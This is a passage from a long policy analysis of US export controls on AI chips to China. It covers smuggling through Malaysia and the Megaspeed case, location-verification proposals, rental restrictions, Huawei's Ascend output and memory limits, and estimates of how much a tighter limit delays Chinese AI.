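In September 2026 Epoch AI published a check on smuggling that uses trade records rather than indictments or informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference of more than $3 billion "consistent with" smuggling.

The gap is more than five times the exports that Malaysia recorded, which is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone, though customs records from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. Server imports can also include machines without restricted chips. At the prices in the Aperia and Supermicro cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. Adding these chips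 to the median could count some of them twice, because the documented cases may already include them.

Malaysian customs have intercepted very little by comparison. They seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, and they link the suspected network to seizures worth just over $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That total is less than 1 per cent of the gap, though the comparison is a little unfair to Malaysia, which required no export permit for these chips until July 2025.

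Public documents also show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips in half a year of Chinese university purchases. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its totals are a minimum.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which a Chinese games company spun off in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. They were worth at least $4.6 billion, and no other buyer in Southeast Asia had imported more. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI based its figure for the case on the 50,000 that were missing. The shortfall does not prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count.

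The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Mint, the New York Times reported that an official visiting a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. When the two departments published this history in November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

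Nvidia's decision may not have ended the supply. Server makers buy Nvidia's chips and sell finished machines, so Nvidia depends on them to name the final customer. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had blocked Megaspeed and one subsidiary, and that it refuses a sale when a server maker names Megaspeed as the buyer. But according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the listing and has asked whether the ban covered its other subsidiaries. NDTV reports that trade data cited by the Financial Times show a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, importing $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. That total does not show how much arrived after the June ban.

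The US government could have required a licence from every supplier by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but it did not do so until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. On the same day it added six companies linked to Megaspeed, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay.

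The Commerce Department had added no names to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that the administration was holding back more than 100 companies officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Nobody has shown that this was why Megaspeed had not been listed. But the department listed it only about two weeks after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. The timing suggests that political pressure, more than new evidence about chips, ended the delay.

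Lawyers may still dispute what the listing covers. McGuire points out that it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission matters because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. BIS replies that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

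Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no illegal transfers, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

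The evidence is mixed. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed contracts worth $13.3 billion, and the records do not show that any hardware reached China, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. Some of the contracts were for computing services, which would fit a large offshore rental business. But The Information alleges that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If true, the allegation would raise Epoch AI's total for documented cases from 282,000 to as much as 410,000 H100-equivalents.

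Investigators suspected Megaspeed in 2024, but the government left it free to buy from any willing supplier for most of the next two years. Investigators have not yet reached a conclusion.

### What location checks can and cannot do

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. It would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

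Its prospects improved after the scandal at Nvidia. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

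One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a correct reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres. A computer in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still somewhere near Johor and not in China.

A chip that does not respond to a check might be broken, switched off or smuggled, so an inspector would still have to visit, but would know which site to visit. At Megaspeed, regular checks could have shown within days that thousands of chips had stopped responding, without waiting for a count of the machines.

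Location checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a Blackwell that ByteDance uses in Johor is where its owner said it would be. The checks also help less with chips that exporters have already shipped, unless Nvidia can add the feature through software and the owners install it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he worries that foreign customers will avoid American chips in the same way.

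The comparison is partly fair, because an honest buyer might dislike a chip that reports its position to an American company. But the satellite law put every export under strict licensing, while a location check lets the sale go ahead. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia said just before Huang testified to senators on 3 December that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own location technology. If Nvidia can do this for selected customers, "infeasible" is probably too strong, although the bill would still create compliance costs.

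### Inspectors and audits

With more staff, BIS could visit more data centres and check the chips there against sales records. The administration says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations and raised export-control penalties 18-fold compared with the Biden years. We can't tell from these figures whether smugglers face a greater risk, because smuggling may have tripled between 2024 and 2025.

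Inspectors also need help from foreign governments. Singapore's police joined the visit to Megaspeed, but Singapore does not enforce American export controls. It prosecutes breaches of its own laws, such as lying to a server supplier about who will use the equipment. A data-centre operator there can therefore break an American rule without committing a local crime.

Commerce Department investigators had done their work but their superiors had not acted, so extra staff would not have solved the problem. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed requiring a decision within 30 days on whether to blacklist Megaspeed. A general deadline like this would cost less than hiring hundreds of inspectors, but would make it harder for a president to use blacklisting as a bargaining tool with Beijing.

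Audits by sellers are another option. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that intermediaries face stricter checks and that chipmakers confirm their products reach only authorised buyers. BIS's new rule already requires suppliers to investigate who owns a data centre's customers. But a check before the sale cannot show where the chips will be a year later, and C4ADS also calls for verification afterwards.

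Sellers have little reason to look hard at a good customer. Dell stopped selling to Aperia over diversion concerns in February 2025, the same month that Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia, which denies wrongdoing, had been an official Nvidia cloud partner. Auditors also have little reason to look hard when the customer pays them, as with Megaspeed's census. An auditor who reported to BIS and couldn't be dismissed by the customer would be more credible, but the audits would also mean expense and delays for honest cloud companies.

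### How much smuggling would remain

Two alleged schemes account for most of the documented smuggling, which gives some reason for optimism. If location checks and audits had stopped both, the remaining documented cases would total about 30,000 H100-equivalents over two years. If those cases were also a quarter of the real amount, smugglers would still have delivered about 120,000, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate. The real amount could be larger, because small deals are harder to detect than a missing warehouse of servers.

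A cut of that size would help preserve an American lead. The remaining chips would still provide several times the computing power that DePue estimates for the five largest Chinese training runs he studied, although chips scattered among dozens of buyers cannot train one large model. The cut would do little to keep leading-edge chips from the Chinese military, which may need only a small number.

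### The effect of closing rentals

Other controls also create demand for smuggled chips. Rentals supply roughly a fifth of Chinese compute, and most of that capacity is legal only until February 2027 unless BIS grants licences. Chinese firms that lose it will be willing to pay more for smuggled chips. If they replaced a quarter of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents they rent with smuggled chips, smugglers would have to bring in 300,000, on top of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

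Restricting legal chip sales may have increased smuggling in 2025. After Washington restricted the H20 in April, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington eased the restriction. The evidence is ambiguous because the most popular smuggled chip was the more powerful B200, which buyers may have wanted even if they could get H20s.

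In November 2026 three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to reserve rented capacity abroad before Washington restricted it. Two of them said traders in China had also begun stockpiling restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. These purchases show that the grey market reacts within days to the prospect of tighter rules, and that an announcement can increase smuggling before enforcement begins. They do not prove that former renters were turning to smugglers, because the traders were expecting a crackdown on smuggling.

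Several things limit the switch from renting chips to smuggling them. Smuggled servers cost perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a rental ban would make them scarcer and more expensive. They come without a warranty, and a developer who needs several thousand matching chips in one place may struggle to buy them from dealers. Large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have businesses outside China that American sanctions could hurt. Start-ups have less to lose but can afford fewer chips.

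The greater danger may be the hardware already in Southeast Asia. An operator that loses its Chinese tenants may own thousands of Blackwell chips that are worth more in China than in Johor. Some in the industry have warned that the smallest operators may be tempted to sell. The chips are easier to track now, while they are in known buildings, than they will be after the leases end. Nvidia has not yet named the cloud providers that must use its location technology, and it should put operators with mostly Chinese customers first.

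## How far the American and Chinese chip industries are separated

The separation of the American and Chinese chip industries is already far advanced in sales of finished chips. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI. According to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*, the research firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would drop from 40 per cent to 8 per cent by the end of 2026. But leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia hardware, and Huawei still builds many of its own processors with foreign memory. Some opponents of a zero target argue that the two industries are still too connected for Washington to separate them. Others think Washington could do it but expect the United States to lose more than China.

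### CUDA and CANN

Most AI developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch rather than programming the chip directly. The framework divides a model into standard operations and runs each one with a kernel, a short program that engineers have tuned for the chip. Nvidia's kernels are part of CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. A developer who switches to Huawei's Ascend chips can keep much of the PyTorch code, but a single slow kernel can slow the whole model, and a missing one can stop it from running.

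Software can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. An Epoch AI report on Huawei cites a test in which Nvidia's GB300 produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. DeepSeek ran into software problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

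Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. Nvidia benefits too, because laboratories that push its chips to their limits expose faults that it can repair or design out of the next generation. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could build a similar relationship with Chinese laboratories, which are short of computing power and often publish their designs. Huawei has released many components of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, for anyone to modify. Its Ascend 950 can also run code organised the way CUDA code is, which earlier Ascends could not. However, Epoch AI thinks CANN is years behind CUDA.

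A ban on new sales and rentals would not break this link immediately, because the Nvidia chips already in China would keep running CUDA, as would the workstation cards that need no licence.

Alibaba and Nvidia can evidently go on sharing software while their governments separate the hardware, but Alibaba is also preparing to manage without Nvidia. In September 2025 Alibaba announced that it would build Nvidia's "physical AI" software, a set of tools for training robots and self-driving cars in simulation, into its cloud platform. The partnership gives Nvidia a way to keep Chinese robotics engineers using its tools even when it can sell few chips in China. Alibaba also designs its own processors, and it expanded its use of them after the November rule, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026).

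### Foreign factories and Chinese designs

Nvidia and many Chinese chip designers have no factories and pay foundries to manufacture their chips. TSMC and Samsung are the leading foundries outside mainland China, and SMIC is the main Chinese one. Foundries label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number usually means more transistors in the same area. Most leading AI chips need a process of 7 nanometres or below.

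SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China.

Chinese designers therefore have a lot to gain from foreign foundries. Epoch AI values the 7-nanometre wafers that Huawei got from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, at about $500 million. TSMC stopped that supply, but a source told Reuters that some other Chinese AI chip designers could still use its 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Reuters could not verify how those chips were made.

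The remote access rule also covers these manufacturing orders. Under a January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that a processor made at 16 nanometres or below was a controlled data-centre chip if it met certain transistor counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome that presumption, which involved approved designers, approved packaging companies and "authorized" designers who met set criteria. In practice, a foundry or packager could check a Chinese design, for example by counting its transistors, and ship the chips without asking the US government.

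Since 19 November, a design can no longer pass that check if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China. Either the designer must be approved or authorised, or the foundry needs a licence. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

The change also affects some American partners. Only designers from Taiwan or certain allied countries can qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies cannot. Israeli companies that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption to their orders.

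### Shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi

TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customer had a US licence, according to two people cited by The Straits Times. Those customers can still use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips have no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. TSMC has said publicly only that it would comply with the rule.

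The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some deliveries. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, but the newspaper did not establish that either had lost shipments, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The suspension did not cover every chip for the two companies, and its scale is unconfirmed (박, 2026, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*).

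CafeF's *Không có "danh sách đen" nào* corrects social media posts that said TSMC had cut off Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. The rule depends on where a chip's designer has its headquarters, so it probably doesn't directly cover the Qualcomm and MediaTek processors in many of these companies' phones. Xiaomi is more exposed through its own XRING chip, which TSMC reportedly makes on a 3-nanometre process. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license phone chips, but that the wait could seriously delay production.

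The controls have hurt some companies with no connection to China. TSMC also held shipments for non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Cars, televisions and phones all use chips made on 14 and 16 nanometre processes, which are about ten years old.

This part of the rule reduces Chinese access to alternatives to American chips, but not to American chips themselves. That makes any limit on Nvidia harder to get around. It may also help Huawei, which could not openly use TSMC anyway. If Baidu or ByteDance cannot get their own designs made abroad, they have more reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips or to compete with Huawei for manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

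### Memory for Huawei's chips

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, before American controls on this memory took effect. Huawei has been using up that stock since then.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, and traces the memory in each type.

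| Ascend chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's total and its estimate that an Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100. On these figures, more than two-fifths of the computing power that Huawei will produce this year depends on foreign memory. Many of the processors in the 910C, which Huawei sold as its best chip in 2025, reportedly came from TSMC too, so that chip was largely a foreign product. The estimate of smuggled memory is weak. Epoch AI inferred it from jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung chips and calls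 it highly speculative.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. After that, Huawei's chip output will depend on how much memory smugglers can bring in and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and will use 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other designers.

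### Under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. That share rises to only 6 per cent if we take the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has on average nearly seven times the computing power.

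The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, which it describes as very generous, and still gives 4 per cent for that year, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Both estimates compare peak arithmetic, and Huawei looks better on other measures. Memory bandwidth per dollar is a reasonable measure for some kinds of inference, and a 950DT at an assumed price of $20,000 matches a $40,000 B300 on it. But Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia.

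Another comparison makes Huawei look better than it should. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI gives it half the H100's computing power. The two chips do about the same number of operations per second only if the Ascend uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit ones, because the H100, like other Hopper chips, has no special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

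Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It multiplied Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte.

| Year | Memory gap | Gap in computing power per gigabyte | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap closes quickly as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which cancels much of the gain. In 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents with domestic memory, and Nvidia would make nearly a hundred million. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as the domestic supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, would raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

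### An earlier launch in 2027

On 17 September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said that the Ascend 960DT, the version intended for training, would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei plans to release a second version, the 960PR, in the third quarter, the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each generation with roughly twice the computing power of the last.

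Before this change, Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's best chip would have about 17.5 times the peak computing power of Huawei's in 2027. If the 960 doubles the 950's performance on the new schedule, the ratio would be closer to nine. It is about seven now, so Huawei would still fall further behind, but more slowly than forecast.

Launching the Ascend 960 earlier does not give Huawei more memory. If the chip did twice the arithmetic with the same amount of memory, Huawei could at most double the computing power it gets from Chinese supply, to roughly 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei admitted at the same event that its supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

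Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment. A planned system would join 8,192. At that size, data moving between distant chips passes through shared parts of the network, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together. Huawei's newly announced system for the Ascend 960 has 4,096 chips, and the analyst Rui Ma noted that it appeared smaller than the one Huawei had previously outlined, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Epoch AI had listed that earlier design at 15,488 chips.

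In the longer term, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking two or more layers of processor circuits to get around SMIC's limits. It plans to try this on phone chips first and bring it to the Ascend line in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors, made on a much denser process, in 2028.

LogicFolding creates another link with foreign industry because Huawei's partners need machines that bond silicon layers together very precisely. American export controls do not cover most of these machines, though Washington could ask allies to restrict them too. The leading maker of one type, the Dutch company Besi, got about 27 per cent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies are racing to build their own, and one of them, Naura, showed a bonding machine in March 2026.

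### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The cluster would do about as much arithmetic per second as 80,000 H100s, almost the same as the 36,000 Blackwells that ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani in Malaysia.

DeepSeek intends to run its models on the cluster but still trains on Nvidia chips. DePue's fingerprinting supports this, since both DeepSeek-V4 models he examined matched the layouts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The company has therefore moved the work that depends least on CUDA. A developer can tune a finished model for a new chip once and then run it millions of times, whereas researchers constantly change their training code and need each new version to work.

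Some Chinese developers have started to train models on domestic chips as well, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. If DeepSeek trained a leading model on them, that would be the clearest sign that the software link was breaking.

### The case for keeping Chinese customers

Jensen Huang made the best-known version of the dependence argument as head of Nvidia. The Brookings commentary of February 2026 added that selling chips to China does little harm if superintelligence is not near. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes an industrial case.

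Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips avoid CANN and write kernels and libraries for CUDA that make those chips more useful to other users. Chinese companies also publish many of the models that developers elsewhere download. If those companies tune their models for Ascend, buyers in Egypt or Malaysia, where Huawei is exploring sales, have a reason to choose Huawei.

ITIF argues that American chip companies use revenue from one generation of chips to develop the next, so losing the Chinese market weakens them everywhere. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market for AI computing could reach $96 billion by 2030.

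Huawei, meanwhile, would lose bug reports as well as revenue.

Events since 2022 fit parts of this account. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Hugging Face observes that Chinese chip production accelerated as the US tightened its controls, though that is only a correlation. The revenue argument is even weaker now, because Nvidia is so short of memory that it is reducing the amount in a future flagship chip, so it could probably sell elsewhere most of what it cannot sell in China.

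### Beijing's position

China's ministries have objected since 2022 that the controls abuse national security as a justification and damage global supply chains. The Straits Times reported that Beijing also warned Washington it would retaliate for the November rule.

But when Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held back most of the chips. It has also been pushing domestic suppliers to meet up to 80 per cent of China's demand. This makes sense if Beijing wants to be free to buy American chips without relying on them. Wei Shaojun expressed the same idea when he said that China imports "to catch up better", and it is a poor basis for an American policy of keeping China dependent.

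Supporters of tight limits reply that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells. The timing supports them, since Huawei released CANN four years before the first American controls on AI chips. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to use CANN, but that is a smaller effect than the one Huang described.

### A shortage of chips, not customers

The claim that American chip sales to China would deprive Huawei of business also assumes that Huawei needs more customers. Huawei has raised prices and has unfilled orders, which supports the Institute for Progress's view that it can already sell every chip it makes. Its output depends on memory and manufacturing capacity, and Washington restricts its access to both.

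The software part of the dependence argument is harder to dismiss. Huawei's CANN software can improve even if the company makes few chips, as long as demanding developers use them, and DeepSeek is among the most demanding. Selling H200s for training might keep Chinese researchers on Nvidia's CUDA where Huawei is weakest. But Beijing wants companies to run their models on Chinese chips, so Huawei would still have inference and could keep improving its software there.

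Renting chips also kept researchers on CUDA, so the November rule is an early test of the software argument. Radar Digital reports that within days Moonshot had dropped a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent expected a delay to its Hunyuan model. Supporters of tight limits hope for delays like Tencent's, but Alibaba's greater use of its own chips, reported at the same time, is closer to what Huang warned about.

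The production limit will also ease. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than the Institute for Progress expects all Chinese firms to have in 2027. To sell that many chips, Huawei would need many customers and good software to keep them. The argument for selling American chips to China to hold Huawei back may therefore be stronger in 2030 than now, although Beijing would have less need to buy them by then.

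## Measuring what a tighter limit gains

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without a limit, so the gain from one is always an estimate. The effect on compute is fairly straightforward to estimate, because chips can in principle be counted. Most supporters of a tight limit care more about the models that Chinese firms build with those chips, and the effect on those is much harder to estimate.

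### Months of compute delay

In November 2026 ChinaTalk modelled the effect of the remote access rule as a delay. With a three-month delay, for example, Chinese firms would have in June the compute they would otherwise have had in March. The model counts only clusters large enough for frontier training, including those abroad.

The result depends heavily on the share of rented compute the rule stops. Each additional 10 percentage points adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk relates this share to how much rented compute the rule covers, how much of that BIS then licenses, and how much of the rest reaches Chinese firms anyway.

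For each of three cases, the table multiplies together the share covered, the share that BIS refuses and the share that does not leak. The percentages in the first three columns are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Covered by the rule | Licensed by BIS | Leaked | Rented compute stopped | Delay by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30% | about 30% | a little over 3 months |
| 95% | 25% | 15% | about 60% | a little over 6 months |
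| 98% | 4% | 4% | about 90% | a little over 9 months |

The 30 per cent case could arise if BIS interpreted the exemption for recommendation software loosely. ChinaTalk thinks the rule legally covers nearly all the visible rented compute, but ByteDance, probably the largest tenant in Johor, runs a video app and might claim the exemption. Former US official Chris McGuire said a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

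The 60 per cent case takes its approval rate from BIS's record on chip sales to China. The 90 per cent case assumes that BIS would refuse almost every applicant and that operators would identify almost every hidden Chinese customer, which is hard to believe after Megaspeed.

BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. Three sites in Johor hold most of the known capacity, so a few decisions could move the outcome from one row to another. Politics may affect those decisions. About a week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive, and ChinaTalk no longer takes enforcement for granted.

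Uncertainty about how much compute the rule stops explains only about half the spread in the model's results. The growth rate of Chinese compute also matters, because the delay is the time it takes to replace what was lost. If Chinese firms lost all their rented clusters today, they would lose a third of their frontier compute, and the remainder would have to grow by half to replace it. The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's compute will nearly double between 2026 and 2027, and at that pace replacing the loss would take seven or eight months.

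ChinaTalk's figure implies that the same complete stop would cause a delay of more than ten months by the end of 2028. The longer delay makes sense if rentals would otherwise have grown faster than the rest of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress expected. The consultancy SemiAnalysis had predicted slower growth, with overseas leasing by the largest Chinese cloud companies doubling by 2029. But it measured leasing in electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt, so the leased compute would more than double.

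The model also leaves out the part of the rule that restricts foreign manufacturing of Chinese chip designs. If that manufacturing stays blocked, the whole rule will reduce China's compute by more than the model estimates.

### From compute to capability

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put American models about 13 months ahead, but the observed lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference mainly to distillation, which it estimates narrows the lead by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk.

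Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of the American advantage adds a little over three months to the lead. A fourfold advantage, or two doublings, should therefore give a lead of 6.5 months. That is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The same arithmetic roughly converts the delays in the table into months of lead. The institute forecasts that Chinese compute will take about 13 months to double. If a doubling corresponds to a little over three months of lead, a month of compute delay adds only about a week. Stopping 30 per cent of rentals would add just under a month to the American lead in models, stopping 60 per cent just over a month and a half, and stopping 90 per cent about two and a half months. These gains are useful to someone who thinks every month counts, but they would not by themselves produce the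 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

This conversion wrongly treats Chinese compute as a single pool. A start-up that rents most of its chips could lose far more time than average, while Alibaba might lose less.

The starting ratio is also open to question, and the size of the gap that needs explaining depends on it. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to customs records analysed by Epoch AI. That sevenfold advantage would imply a lead of only about nine months, leaving less than three months for distillation to explain. The institute's comparison of laboratories is probably the better guide to frontier models, since national totals include many chips that do other work.

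There is little evidence about how much distillation helps. The institute relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That result may be a poor guide to how much a large model gains across all its abilities. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, quoted in the same article, estimates that the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which is similar to the institute's conclusion.

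Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says it brings large gains in some skills and small ones in others. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following American laboratories somewhat above 6.5 months, because a company that waits can also buy older training data cheaply. The institute's estimate for distillation exactly matches the missing months, leaving none to be explained by Chinese researchers' own ideas. That match is a reason for caution, because there is little data to calibrate the estimate.

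### How far behind Chinese models are

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, defines the gap between models as "the time it takes for one country to develop the same capabilities as another". Analysts usually measure it by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. They can do this only after the Chinese model appears, so the gap for the latest American models is still unknown.

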